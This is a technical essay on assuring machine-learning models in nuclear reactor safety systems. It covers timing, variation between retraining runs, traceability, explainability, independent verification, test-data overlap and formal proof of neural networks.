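A worst case is much harder to establish for a GPU. An operating system and a driver schedule its work, other programs compete for memory, and the chip slows down when it gets hot. The NRC's *Guidance on Digital Computer Real-Time Performance* (2015), a draft revision that draws on Preckshot's *Reviewing Real-Time Performance of Nuclear Reactor Safety Systems* (1993), lists design practices to avoid, including interrupts, multitasking, dynamic scheduling and non-deterministic computation. A typical GPU server relies on several of these. The guidance does not ban them, but an applicant who uses them should explain how the design controls the risk.

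Measurement alone will not establish the longest time the system could take to process an image. At ten images a second, a test of a million images takes 28 hours. Even if the slowest image took 40 milliseconds, the test would reveal very little about a stall that happens once a week. According to the NRC's guidance, it is difficult to show that timing tests are complete, while analysis tends to predict extreme delays that cannot occur, so engineers often combine the two. For GPUs, analysis is usually the weaker method because manufacturers seldom publish enough detail about how the chip schedules its work.

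A designer could instead have the watchdog vote to trip whenever the model is late. This fits General Design Criterion 23, which requires a protection system to fail into a safe state, and it means a late output risks an unnecessary shutdown rather than a missed one. A channel that runs ten cycles a second and is late once in ten million cycles would cast a false vote about every 12 days. One vote does not shut the reactor down, but a hot room or a faulty driver could delay two channels at once and cause an unnecessary shutdown.

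Fire watch allows minutes for a response, so a GPU's delays hardly matter, but the time to reach a decision may be unbounded. Suppose the system takes one image a second and, to avoid false alarms, raises the alarm only after five images in a row show fire. If the network recognises a flickering flame in 70 per cent of images, and each image is an independent chance, the alarm takes 16.5 seconds on average. It has no guaranteed maximum, even though the network processes every image on time. Al Rashdan and colleagues recommend setting a worst-case time to decision, so that operators know when to step in, and they want the system to respond at least as fast as a person would. The designer could set that time limit by having the system call an operator if any image has shown fire and it has not reached a decision within a minute.

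### Training the same model twice

The two-input estimator also shows why retraining can produce a different model. Suppose again that x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training record. At each step, the training algorithm changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. Because the inputs are equal, both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. Training moves the sum of the weights to 1, but the random starting values determine how that sum is divided.

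| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Estimate when both inputs read 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Estimate when x₁ = 16.9 and x₂ = 16.3 | 16.84 | 16.36 |
| Vote at a setpoint of 16.5 | trip | no trip |

Both models make no errors on test data from normal operation, so those data cannot be used to distinguish them. Their outputs differ only when the two measurements diverge, which might first happen in an accident.

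Many models can fit the same training data and achieve similar test scores but behave differently elsewhere, a problem researchers call underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues popularised the term in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting values and the order of the examples. On ordinary test images, accuracy was about 76 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated images, accuracy was about 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of more than 2 points.

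For *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 language classifiers to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. On pairs of sentences with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

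Differences between training runs are less worrying when the inputs are familiar. Jordan's later paper, *Calibrated Chaos* (2023), showed that most of the difference in test scores between training runs of standard image classifiers comes from chance in which images are in the test set, and that the runs would score almost the same on a very large test set of the same kind. This offers little reassurance for a reactor trip, because a plant's records contain few or no examples of the conditions in which the trip has to work.

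Developers can make training exactly repeatable by fixing the seed, the order of the data, the software and the hardware, though this sometimes slows training. Thinking Machines mentions one widely used training routine that avoids adding numbers in an unpredictable order but does 40 per cent more arithmetic. Exact repetition helps an auditor confirm where a model came from, but it reproduces only one run. If the plant adds a month of records or changes a software library, the next run may produce a different model, so developers also need to know how much the results vary between runs.

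Al Rashdan and colleagues propose keeping a set of predesigned test cases as a benchmark for later changes, perhaps with an acceptance threshold. For the pressure estimator, such a criterion could work as follows:

1. Before retraining, engineers fix a set of reference cases that covers normal operation, sensor faults and simulated accidents.
2. In every case, the new model's estimate is within 0.1 megapascals of the true pressure.
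3. In every case, it is within 0.05 megapascals of the old model's estimate, or an engineer explains the difference.
4. The developers repeat the training with many seeds, and the estimates for any one case differ by no more than 0.05 megapascals.

Runs A and B fail the fourth condition because they differ by 0.48 megapascals when x₁ is 16.9 and x₂ is 16.3. The developers can also see from this failure that they lack records or simulations in which the two measurements disagree. Penalising large weights would make the runs agree, because every seed would then produce weights close to 0.5 and 0.5 and an estimate of about 16.6. But if the true pressure is 16.9, every run would be about 0.3 megapascals too low, so the second condition is still needed.

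If one training run in 20 produces a bad model, ten runs with different seeds have only a 40 per cent chance of including one, and it takes 59 to reach 95 per cent. For a network with about 1,200 weights, 59 runs would probably take an afternoon. For a large vision model, they could be a serious expense, and the developers might have to settle for fewer runs and a weaker claim. Even if the new model passed, installing it would still need authorisation through configuration control.

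## Traceability, simplicity and explainability

A retrained pressure estimator can meet every acceptance limit even though nobody can say which part of it meets which requirement. Engineers can identify these parts in conventional protection software because they keep a trace, a set of documented links that can be followed in either direction between each requirement, the design element that meets it and the test that shows it is met.

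### One requirement, traced both ways

The trace for the high-pressure trip could look like this:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Each channel votes to trip when the coolant pressure exceeds 16.5 megapascals |
| Design element | The comparator in the channel's trip logic |
| Line of logic | vote = (pressure > 16.5) |
| Test | Feed in 16.49, 16.50 and 16.51, and expect no trip, no trip and trip |

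A reviewer can follow the trace from the requirements down to the code and tests to find any requirement that nobody implemented or tested. Tracing the code back up to the requirements can reveal logic that matches no requirement, such as a line a programmer left in that cancels the vote during maintenance.

Under the NRC's *DI&C-ISG-06*, an applicant should state which variables each trip function monitors, how many sensors it needs and where, how fast it responds, how accurate it is, and under what conditions it operates.

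Galois, a software company, built a demonstration reactor trip system for the NRC with unusually thorough traceability. Galois' *HARDENS* (2021) describes how engineers turned requirements in English into formal statements, and those into theorems about an executable model of the system. They generated some of the code from the model, wrote some by hand, and used the model to generate tests. Galois' *Demonstrating Rigorous Digital Engineering for Nuclear Power Plant Systems* calls the path from English to verified properties "completely traceable". However, *Correct-by-Construction Reactor Protection Systems* (Birla, Carte and colleagues, 2024) reports that another research team found gaps, mostly in the supporting evidence, when it arranged the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe.

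### The same trace for a network

The small network with five inputs, two layers of 32 units and one output has 1,281 parameters (1,216 weights and 65 added constants). In this example, it must estimate the pressure to within 0.1 megapascals anywhere between 12 and 18 megapascals.

No parameter in the network corresponds to this requirement. Nearly all of them affect the estimate at 16.8 megapascals, and most of the same ones affect it at 13. A reviewer also cannot trace a weight back to a requirement, because no individual weight has an identifiable purpose. If the network's estimate levels off at 16.2 megapascals, there is no line of code that sets this limit for the reviewer to find and remove.

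Less traceability is lost if the comparator stays in ordinary code. The setpoint can then still be traced to one line, and only the accuracy requirement cannot be traced further than the network.

It is not clear that this breaks a rule. According to Al Rashdan and colleagues, design control aims to ensure that designers translate inputs correctly into outputs, in enough detail for people outside the design team to verify them. Designers can do this without a separate part for each requirement. A resistor in an analogue amplifier, like a weight in a neural network, helps to meet several requirements, and engineers are content to trace those requirements to the amplifier. But they can also calculate the resistor's effect from the circuit diagram, and there is usually no comparably useful calculation for a weight.

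The proposed substitute is to trace requirements through the data. Al Rashdan and colleagues treat the training set as a design input, which engineers should examine and filter, and they want evidence for each major design decision, such as the size of the network. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC likewise call it crucial to specify what data a model needs and how the data are structured. For the pressure network, the links might be:

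| Link | Example | What a reviewer can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement to data specification | At least 2,000 records between 16 and 18 megapascals, some with a failed sensor | The developers thought about high pressure |
| Specification to dataset | Each record carries its plant and date, or its simulator run | The records exist |
| Dataset to training settings | The architecture, the error measure and the reasons for choosing them | The developers used those records, in a documented way |
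| Trained model to test | 500 separate cases between 16 and 18 megapascals | The estimates are within 0.1 in those cases |

This trace would have revealed that the network's training data included no pressure above 16, because the second row would have been empty. The trace depends on the plant keeping every version of the data and the model.

However, it does not establish what the network learned from the data. Suppose that in every simulated accident the coolant pumps have already stopped by the time the pressure passes 16.5, and that pump speed is one of the five inputs. The network may then learn to treat stopped pumps as a sign of high pressure. Every link in the table is still complete, and the tests pass because the test cases come from the same simulator. If the pressure then rises with the pumps running, the estimate may stay too low. Al Rashdan and colleagues acknowledge that models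 sometimes make correct decisions for the wrong reasons.

A missing requirement also does more harm in a neural network than in ordinary software, where someone reading the code can often notice the gap. A network returns a number for every input, so nothing looks missing.

A language model's output is even harder to trace to its training data. Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, attached the name of the source file to each of 1,304 questions and answers used to train and test a model. The file names make those answers traceable to their documents, but not the answers that the model later writes. For an assistant that looks up calibration tolerances, a link from each answer to a page of the manufacturer's data sheet is probably more useful than any record of its training, because a technician can check the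 answer against that page.

### As simple as possible

The NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2007), the first issue of its guidance on communication between divisions, states, "Safety systems should be as simple as possible." Extra functions bring extra failures and software errors, so functions that are not necessary for safety belong outside the safety system, even if they would make it more reliable. An applicant who adds one anyway should show that it does not significantly increase the likelihood of errors, and should justify their definition of "significantly".

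According to Al Rashdan and colleagues, assessing simplicity takes more engineering judgement than assessing the other design principles, such as independence and redundancy. But regulators do apply it, as in one case that involved no learned model. Modern Power Systems' *The virtues of simplicity* reports that UK regulators found the control and instrumentation architecture of Areva's EPR reactor "overly complex", partly because it relied on two computer systems with many connections between them.

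A small neural network is complex in a different way from the EPR design. *Complexity Awareness as a First Class Citizen* (Elks, 2024) distinguishes objective complexity, the number and variety of parts and links, from cognitive complexity, how hard a system is for an observer to understand. The pressure network has low objective complexity, since it repeats the same few operations and a programmer could write it in about 20 lines. But its cognitive complexity is high, so counting lines of code or connections would understate its complexity.

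Simplicity also makes evidence cheaper to produce. Birla and colleagues, who work at the NRC, hope to get strong assurance for less money by producing the evidence analytically as the design progresses. One of their two technical premises is that the logic of a reactor protection system is simple. If a neural network replaces part of the channel, that premise no longer holds for that part.

In 2024, the three regulators concluded that engineers considering AI should choose the most appropriate technology for the job and keep it as simple as possible, so that they can analyse its failures and few possible failures remain unknown. AI may therefore be the wrong choice where it would "unnecessarily complicate an otherwise straightforward system". This seems to rule out AI for the high-pressure trip, where a transmitter and a comparator already do the job. The argument against AI is much weaker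 where no simple device exists, as with reading thousands of old dials from a camera.

### When a benefit can justify complexity

The same regulators accept that a safety benefit can outweigh the risk of failure. Their example is a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which people handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. If an AI system does the handling, the risk that it damages the containment may be negligible compared with the radiation dose workers avoid. They still advise designers to plan for recovery when the system fails.

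According to Al Rashdan and colleagues, a justification for added complexity has to show that the complexity provides a safety benefit and does not weaken the design's conformance to the other principles. They would accept easier surveillance testing or maintenance as a reason if a safety requirement calls for it. The NRC's 2007 guidance is stricter about what goes inside the safety system, where better reliability alone is not enough justification.

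Fire watch is a good case to try. With an hourly patrol, a fire that starts at a random moment burns for 30 minutes on average before anyone sees it. Suppose a camera with a learned model detects 95 fires in 100 within one minute, and the patrol continues and finds the rest. The average delay falls to

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 30 = 2.45 minutes

This looks like a gain of more than 27 minutes. But suppose a portable heat sensor with a fixed threshold would detect 90 fires in 100 within two minutes. With the patrol, its average delay is

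0.90 × 2 + 0.10 × 30 = 4.8 minutes

A gain of 2.35 minutes, not 27, must therefore justify the learned model's complexity. That may still be enough in a room where fire spreads quickly. If the plant drops the patrol to save money, the five fires in 100 that the camera misses will be found only by chance, and the safety benefit may disappear. The second half of the justification concerns the surroundings, for instance whether a fault in the camera system could disturb safety equipment, and whether staff can resume the watch when the camera system fails.

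### What an explanation adds

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of a conventional system and see when one malfunctions. Explainability covers several ways of giving people a similar understanding of a learned model.

An inherently interpretable model is one that a person can read. In the two-input estimator, a reviewer can see that weights of 0.5 and 0.5 average the measurements, and that weights of 10 and −9 magnify noise. Such a model may be accurate enough when its inputs are a few plant measurements, but nobody has a comparably readable formula for recognising fire in a photograph.

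Explanations after the fact describe a model's behaviour from outside, without changing the model. LIME varies the input slightly, records the output and fits a weighted sum to the results. SHAP divides the difference between an output and a typical output among the inputs. In the earlier example, noise of 0.02 on the first input and −0.02 on the second made the estimator with weights of 10 and −9 read 0.38 too high. SHAP would attribute 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 of the error to the first input and −9 × −0.02 = 0.18 to the second. Such large errors from such small disturbances give a reviewer good reason to reject the model.

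Explanations of this kind can also give false reassurance. Suppose a network averages two measurements correctly up to 16.2 megapascals and then levels off. At 15.5 megapascals, LIME returns weights of about 0.5 and 0.5, which are accurate there and look physically sound. At 16.8 it returns zero for both. A reviewer who asks only about normal operation will approve a model that can never trip the reactor. An explanation that looks right is therefore only weak evidence for a model, though one that looks wrong is strong evidence against it. A plant also cannot rely on explanations to expose errors in use. They barely helped the doctors who received biased advice, although more transparent automation did help people reject wrong proposals.

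Al Rashdan and colleagues want explainable models to compensate for the design review that a deep network does not allow. They ask for the "what" and the "how" but not the "why", and by "how" they mean the success rate of the predictions, which measures performance but does not explain it. More helpfully, they also suggest extracting data from the network's intermediate layers to find which features it relies on. If a fire-detection model relies on the firefighter instead of the flames, developers know which images to add and which tests to write.

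A reviewer can go further and inspect a network's internal mechanisms, meaning the calculations themselves. For small networks, a complete account is possible in principle. In the most common kind, each unit passes on a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero, so for any one input the whole network reduces to a plain weighted sum. The weights in that sum can change from one region of the input range to another, and there can be many regions. With five inputs, a first layer of 32 units can create as many as 242,825 regions, and the second layer can divide each of those again. At one minute per region, reviewing the first layer alone would take about 500 eight-hour days. A trained network may have far fewer regions, but a person still could not hold the complete explanation in mind.

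### Six silenced units

Lee tried inspecting the internals of a language model adapted to reactor safety text. Lee took Gemma-3-1b-it, a small general model from Google, and trained it further on questions and answers about boiling water reactors that another language model had written from official documents. The training method, LoRA, freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices.

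Lee then compared the activity of each unit in the last processing layer before and after this training, picked the six that had changed most, and silenced them by setting their outputs to zero. The test used a fifth of the questions, about 260. The score was BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer:

| Model | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.027 |
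| After training | 0.150 |
| After training, six units silenced | 0.139 |

The drop was statistically significant, and some answers lost important detail. The trained model's answer about a station blackout described the steam-driven pumps and the batteries that control them. With the six units silenced, its answer mentioned only that power is lost and the reactor shuts down.

The evidence is too weak to support Lee's view of this as a pathway to nuclear-grade assurance, in which engineers trace expertise to identifiable circuits and monitor them. Silencing the units removed 0.011 of a gain of 0.123, so about 91 per cent of the improvement came from elsewhere. Lee reports no comparison with silencing six randomly chosen units, which might also have lowered the score. As Lee acknowledges, BLEU does not measure whether an answer is true. Part of the original gain may also reflect style, because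 training cut the average answer from 71 words to 23.

Lee's names for the units are explanations that go beyond the evidence. Lee calls one the "Procedural Logic Neuron" because silencing it garbled an answer about switching from one set of emergency procedures to another, but silencing that unit alone had no statistically significant effect on the score. Lee also links a second unit to wrong expansions of acronyms, such as "Bushel-Wall Reactor", but that phrase came from the original model, before the training or any silencing. A regulator who saw only the names might believe that Lee had found the part of the model that follows procedures.

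### The argument from understanding

Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, argues that assurance depends on people's understanding. Decision makers must understand the risks well enough to make valid decisions and accept responsibility for them. Bloomfield generalises this requirement from a principle in the UK's nuclear safety assessment rules. Documents matter because they demonstrate and communicate that understanding. A safety case that nobody understands fails at its purpose, even if every statement in it is correct. This applies even to mathematically proved software, because someone still has to know whether the proved properties are the right ones and how far to trust the tools.

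Taken strictly, this would exclude any network that people cannot follow. But Bloomfield borrows an account of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, in which simplified models count if they are "true enough" for the purpose. What people need to understand then depends on the decision. In the earlier example, a channel trips on the higher of its own reading and a network's estimate. The network can make a working channel trip early but never late, so a reviewer can judge the risk of a missed trip without examining how the network works. If the network replaces the transmitter, the reviewer has to know when its estimate is too low, and there is no similarly short explanation of that.

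Nuclear engineers also rely on formulas fitted to experiments, for example to predict when boiling water will stop cooling a fuel rod properly. They do not derive every coefficient from physics, but they know the range of conditions the experiments covered, and the formula has few enough terms for them to see how it behaves within that range. This suggests that people can accept a fitted function without understanding its mechanism, provided they understand its limits. A neural network with five inputs could come fairly close to that standard, but a vision model is much further away because nobody can list the range of images it might be given.

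A harder problem for the argument is that people judge their own understanding badly. Bloomfield cites the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a system in detail, even a simple one, until someone asks them to explain it step by step. To make people demonstrate their understanding, Bloomfield proposes that each write a statement of what they understand and why it is enough. Reviewers might also have to find flaws in plausible automated outputs or defend a case without the software that helped to build it. Bloomfield describes this work as preliminary, and trials are still to come, so nobody knows whether such statements lead to better decisions. The gaps found in Galois's evidence mildly support the idea that setting out an argument explicitly exposes its weak points.

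The argument is most convincing where AI writes the assurance documents. An assistant could fill in a trace of 400 links in minutes, but it might link the 16.5 megapascal requirement to a test that stops at 16.4, and the table would still look complete. If 2 per cent of the links were wrong, an engineer who checked 50 at random would miss all eight errors about one time in three. For a trip function, somebody would have to read every test.

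## Verification by review, test and proof

In the US, Criterion III of Appendix B, the quality assurance rules for safety-related equipment, requires people other than the designers to verify a design. Al Rashdan and colleagues list three methods of verification: reviewing the design, repeating a calculation in another way, and testing the equipment under the worst conditions it could meet in the plant. For small neural networks, verifiers can now also use mathematical proof, which covers every input in a range at once.

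### Independent verifiers

For software, the NRC's staff accept the methods of IEEE 1012, the verification standard with four integrity levels. At the highest level, verifiers need three kinds of independence from the designers:

- technical: they form their own understanding of the problem and, where possible, use their own tools
- managerial: they report to someone other than the manager who needs the design finished
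- financial: the design team does not control their budget

Verifiers may work for the same company as the designers if they can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. According to Al Rashdan and colleagues, designers may propose the acceptance criteria, but the verifiers write their own test procedures and confirm for themselves that the results meet the criteria. An industry rule of thumb is that good verification takes as much work as the original design. A computer can train a small network in minutes, so verifying one well probably takes far more work than designing it.

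Using a learned model does not affect managerial and financial independence, which depend on how the organisation is structured. Technical independence is harder to achieve, because two teams with separate managers and budgets may still use the same public photographs, feature extractor or simulator, and so miss the same errors.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems* describes a similar difficulty with ordinary digital equipment. Reviewers can trace the connections in an analogue system by following its wires and pipes, but the dependencies in a digital system are less obvious. In a learned model, shared data adds another dependency that does not appear in a wiring diagram.

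### What a reviewer can still check

A reviewer who reads "pressure > 165" in a program will spot the missing decimal point, but will not notice if a similar slip changes one of the small pressure network's 1,281 parameters from 0.52 to 5.2, because 5.2 does not look wrong in the list of numbers.

However, the parameters are only part of the design. A reviewer can read the code that converts units, resizes images and carries out the network's arithmetic. They can also look up the highest pressure in the training data and check labels. If 1 per cent of 10,000 gauge photographs are labelled with the wrong reading, a reviewer who checks 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

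The choice of architecture can also make the parameters more informative. Suppose the designers allow no negative weights in the pressure network, and its five inputs all normally rise with pressure. The estimate cannot fall when any input rises. It also cannot climb and then level off at 16.2 megapascals, because sums with positive weights, passed through units that only replace negative values with zero, can bend upwards but not downwards. A reviewer can confirm both properties by checking the list for negative weights. The restriction may reduce accuracy, since the true relationship may bend downwards.

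A learned model's calculation can be repeated by running the same parameters in a second software library, which checks the arithmetic, or by estimating the same quantity from the laws of physics. The second method gives much stronger evidence because it checks the answer itself. For a model that detects fire in photographs, the only comparable check is to have a person look at the photograph.

### Full coverage, wrong answer

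Testers of ordinary software measure code coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that their tests run. A line that no test has run may contain an undetected error. A neural network runs the same few lines for every input, so one test can run all of them.

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed a substitute for code coverage called neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. In their experiments, ten random inputs ran all the code in every network but activated at most 34 per cent of any network's units.

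Neuron coverage can still be complete when a network is useless. Take a network with one input x, the measured pressure, and two units. ReLU is the usual name for the step that passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero:

estimate = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 16.2)

The estimate is correct up to 16.2 megapascals and stays at 16.2 at higher pressures. A single test at 16.25 activates both units. The estimate is then 0.05 too low, which is within the tolerance of 0.1. The verifiers could therefore report full neuron coverage and no failures for a network that can never trip the reactor at 16.5.

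In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues deliberately raised neuron coverage. The resulting tests found fewer defects, used less natural images and favoured some predictions over others. High coverage is therefore poor evidence that the tests are good, but low coverage can still be a useful warning because it means that the tests never activated some parts of the network.

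For a pressure estimator, coverage of plant conditions is more useful. Verifiers could combine 13 pressures from 12 to 18 megapascals, 10 power levels, 5 pump states and 6 sensor conditions (no fault, or a fault in one of the five inputs). A computer can run all 3,900 combinations in seconds. The conditions in photographs of fires cannot be reduced to such a short list.

Accuracy can be misleading when the important class is rare in a dataset. If one image in 1,000 shows a fire, a model that never raises the alarm is 99.9 per cent accurate. Al Rashdan and colleagues warn about such datasets and suggest that several measures may be necessary. Missed fires and false alarms should at least have separate limits.

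### Test data that the model has already seen

A test also gives too good a result if the model has already trained on some of the test data. If a share s of the test images also appeared in training, then

measured error = s × (error on seen images) + (1 − s) × (error on new images)

Suppose a model that reads gauges misreads 0.1 per cent of the images it was trained on and 5 per cent of new ones. If 40 per cent of the test images were also in the training set, the measured error will be about 3 per cent, but the error on new images in the plant will be 5 per cent.

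Training and test data often overlap, even when they have been carefully prepared. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2020) found that 10 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, had duplicates in its training set. Al Rashdan and colleagues warn that overlap between public collections may make verification results look better than they should. Using a public feature extractor makes this worse, because its makers may have trained it on images that the verifiers later choose for the test.

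Software can easily find identical files, but near-duplicates in the plant's own data may matter more. If a camera films a gauge at ten frames a second and the developers shuffle the frames before splitting them into training and test sets, almost every test frame will have a near-duplicate in the training set. Pressure records taken a minute apart have the same problem. Developers can avoid this by assigning whole gauges, or whole fuel cycles, to either training or testing. If 10,000 photographs show only 20 gauges and all 20 appear in training, the test does not measure how well the model reads a 21st.

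Repeated testing can cause a similar error even when no images are shared. Suppose 40 versions of a model all have a true error rate of 2 per cent, and the developers test each on the same 1,500 images. The lowest measured error rate will typically be about 1.2 per cent, through luck alone. Independent verifiers can prevent this by keeping the test images to themselves and letting the designers submit only one finished model.

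### New images from old data

The generative adversarial network that Al Rashdan and colleagues propose for making "guaranteed unique" images could also supply the verifiers with test data. Someone would have to check the images for copies, since generative networks sometimes reproduce their training images almost exactly. But even without copies, having different image files would not give the verifiers the independent evidence about fires that they need.

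Say that 5 per cent of real fires start in an electrical cabinet with nobody nearby, and that the collection behind the generator contains no such fires. The detector misses half of them and 1 per cent of all others. Its true miss rate is

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 3.45 per cent

If the generator never produces a cabinet fire, the test will give about 1 per cent. The margin of error is roughly 0.6 percentage points with 1,000 generated images and 0.06 with 100,000. More images only make the verifiers more confident in the wrong number, because computation on a dataset cannot add information about the world that the dataset lacked. This is a general result in information theory called the data processing inequality.

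Generated images are better for finding faults in the detector than for showing that it has none. If the detector misses a generated fire that a person judges realistic, the designers have learned of a possible fault. The verifiers still need to test the detector on real fires, even if it detects 100,000 generated ones.

Verifiers can easily produce independent images of gauges by setting a spare gauge to known values and photographing it under the plant's own lights. For fires, Al Rashdan and colleagues mention playing videos in front of the camera or feeding them directly to the model. But a screen differs from a flame in brightness and sharpness, and a direct feed bypasses the camera, so the verifiers would have to justify using either method in place of a full test.

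### Proof over a range of inputs

A test checks one input, while formal verification tries to prove that a statement is true for every input in a range. Take a network with two inputs and two units:

y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)

Suppose a ranges from 0.9 to 1.0, b ranges from 0.1 to 0.2, and y must always be at least 0.15.

Bound propagation carries ranges through the network one step at a time. In its simplest form it uses intervals:

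1. a + b lies between 1.0 and 1.2.
2. a − b lies between 0.7 and 0.9.
3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
4. y lies between 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 and 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5.

This calculation cannot prove the requirement, because 0.1 is below 0.15. It doesn't show that the network breaks the requirement either, because the lower bound combines a = 0.9 in the first unit with a = 1.0 in the second, and a cannot have both values at once.

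An exact solver keeps track of the fact that both units use the same a. Since both sums are positive,

y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b

and y lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The requirement is met with room to spare.

Intervals can also prove the requirement if the solver splits the range of a. For a from 0.9 to 0.95, the lower bound is 1.0 − 0.85 = 0.15, and for a from 0.95 to 1.0 it is 1.05 − 0.9 = 0.15. One split is therefore enough, though with no margin. This method is called branch and bound. The leading tools combine it with better bounds, which they compute by passing formulas such as a + b through the network instead of ranges.

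The difficulty comes from units whose sum might be positive or negative. If a unit's sum s can be anything from −1 to 1, a tool may replace ReLU(s) with every value between 0 and (s + 1)/2. At s = 0 the true value is 0, but the approximation allows values up to 0.5, and such gaps add up over many layers. An exact solver considers both cases for each of these units, so 20 of them can require checking about a million combinations. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) notes that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which in practice means every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

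Exact solvers still work well on small networks. The pressure network may have far too many regions for a person to review one by one, but a solver can discard most of them in large groups.

### What the tools can handle

An annual competition measures the state of the art. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved the stated property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, in 1,182. The networks differed enormously in size:

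| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is right throughout a range of flight conditions |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | The estimate stays in the expected range, or moves in the right direction |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives a tiny change to every pixel |
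| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

Some of the problems for the network with 138 million parameters let only a single pixel vary, so the last row does not mean that every property of a network that size can be proved. The 94 per cent also depends on which problems people proposed. The transformer problems, for example, exclude images that were too easy to verify and images that already had a known counterexample.

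The collision avoidance networks are the best guide to whether a pressure estimator can be verified. They have five inputs and 300 units, compared with 64 units in the pressure network. Some of the original proofs took days or never finished, while the competition allows 116 seconds for each. A nuclear verifier could let a computer run for weeks, which is probably more than enough time to verify a network the size of the pressure estimator.

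### Who checks the verifier

Verification tools are software and have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that Ladner and colleagues counted as incorrect, or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed tool had 94. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They overrule a claimed proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a false proof can pass unnoticed if every tool misses the counterexample.

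Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, point out that a counterexample is easy to confirm. Anyone can run the network on it. A report that no error exists is much harder to confirm, so they had their tool produce a proof that a separate program can check. In the two-unit example, a tool claims that no allowed input gives a y below 0.15. Its certificate could consist of one line:

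b ≥ 0.1, so 2b ≥ 0.2, which contradicts 2b < 0.15

A program that checks such lines needs only multiplication and addition, so it can be far simpler than the tool that searched for the proof. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have built an independent checker for proofs produced by the verifier Marabou.

Certificates would suit nuclear verification because they provide evidence that doesn't depend on how the tool was developed. The competition's runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no answers marked incorrect. Its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A regulator would probably reject it on its development records, but would need those records much less if able to check each proof. The competition doesn't require certificates yet, though its organisers name them as a long-term goal.

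Rounding leaves another gap, because most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the processor it runs on rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues had to make special rules for counterexamples so close to the limit that rounding determines whether they count. For a pressure channel, the solution is to prove slightly more than the requirement, for instance 16.51 megapascals instead of 16.5, and to show that rounding errors stay below the difference. The verifiers also have to use the parameters exactly as installed, since engineers sometimes store them with fewer digits to fit a smaller chip.

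### A pressure limit has a specification

A verifier needs the requirement in mathematical form. "The estimate must be within 0.1 megapascals of the true pressure" is almost in that form, but the true pressure is not one of the network's inputs, so someone has to state which measurements can occur at each pressure.

For the two-input estimator, suppose that both measurements are always within 0.02 megapascals of the true pressure. The requirement becomes: for every true pressure from 16.6 to 18, and every allowed pair of measurements, the estimate is at least 16.5. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the lowest possible estimate is 16.58, so the requirement is met. With weights of 10 and −9, the verifier finds a counterexample at measurements of 16.58 and 16.62:

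10 × 16.58 − 9 × 16.62 = 16.22

A test on records in which the two measurements agree would have passed both sets of weights.

The proof for the first set depends on the figure of 0.02 being right. If a leak makes one measurement read 0.6 too low, the proof no longer applies, even though it contains no errors. Engineers may also take the 0.02 figure from the same simulator as the training data, in which case the proof and the tests share an assumption.

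Recent standards for machine learning in safety-critical systems recommend writing such specifications in three steps, according to *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues of methods for the European particle physics laboratory. A safety engineer states what must not happen, a control engineer turns that into concrete limits, and a specialist in formal methods encodes the limits for the tool. They often have to repeat these steps, partly because the three professions use different terms.

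The tools also limit which properties people can check. CEA-List's *Verification of neural networks* notes that the languages for describing a network's expected behaviour can express more than the tools can handle. For example, the requirement "if the measured pressure rises, the estimate must not fall" compares two runs of the same network, and the competition's old specification format could not express such comparisons. A new format released in 2026 can, and several of the competing tools already support it.

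### Controllers and loops

A trip estimator turns one set of measurements into one number. A controller is harder to verify because its output changes the plant, which changes the controller's next input. Verification therefore requires a mathematical model of the plant as well as the network. Many tools analyse this feedback loop for a fixed number of steps. If the controller acts every 0.1 seconds, a proof over 50 steps covers five seconds of operation.

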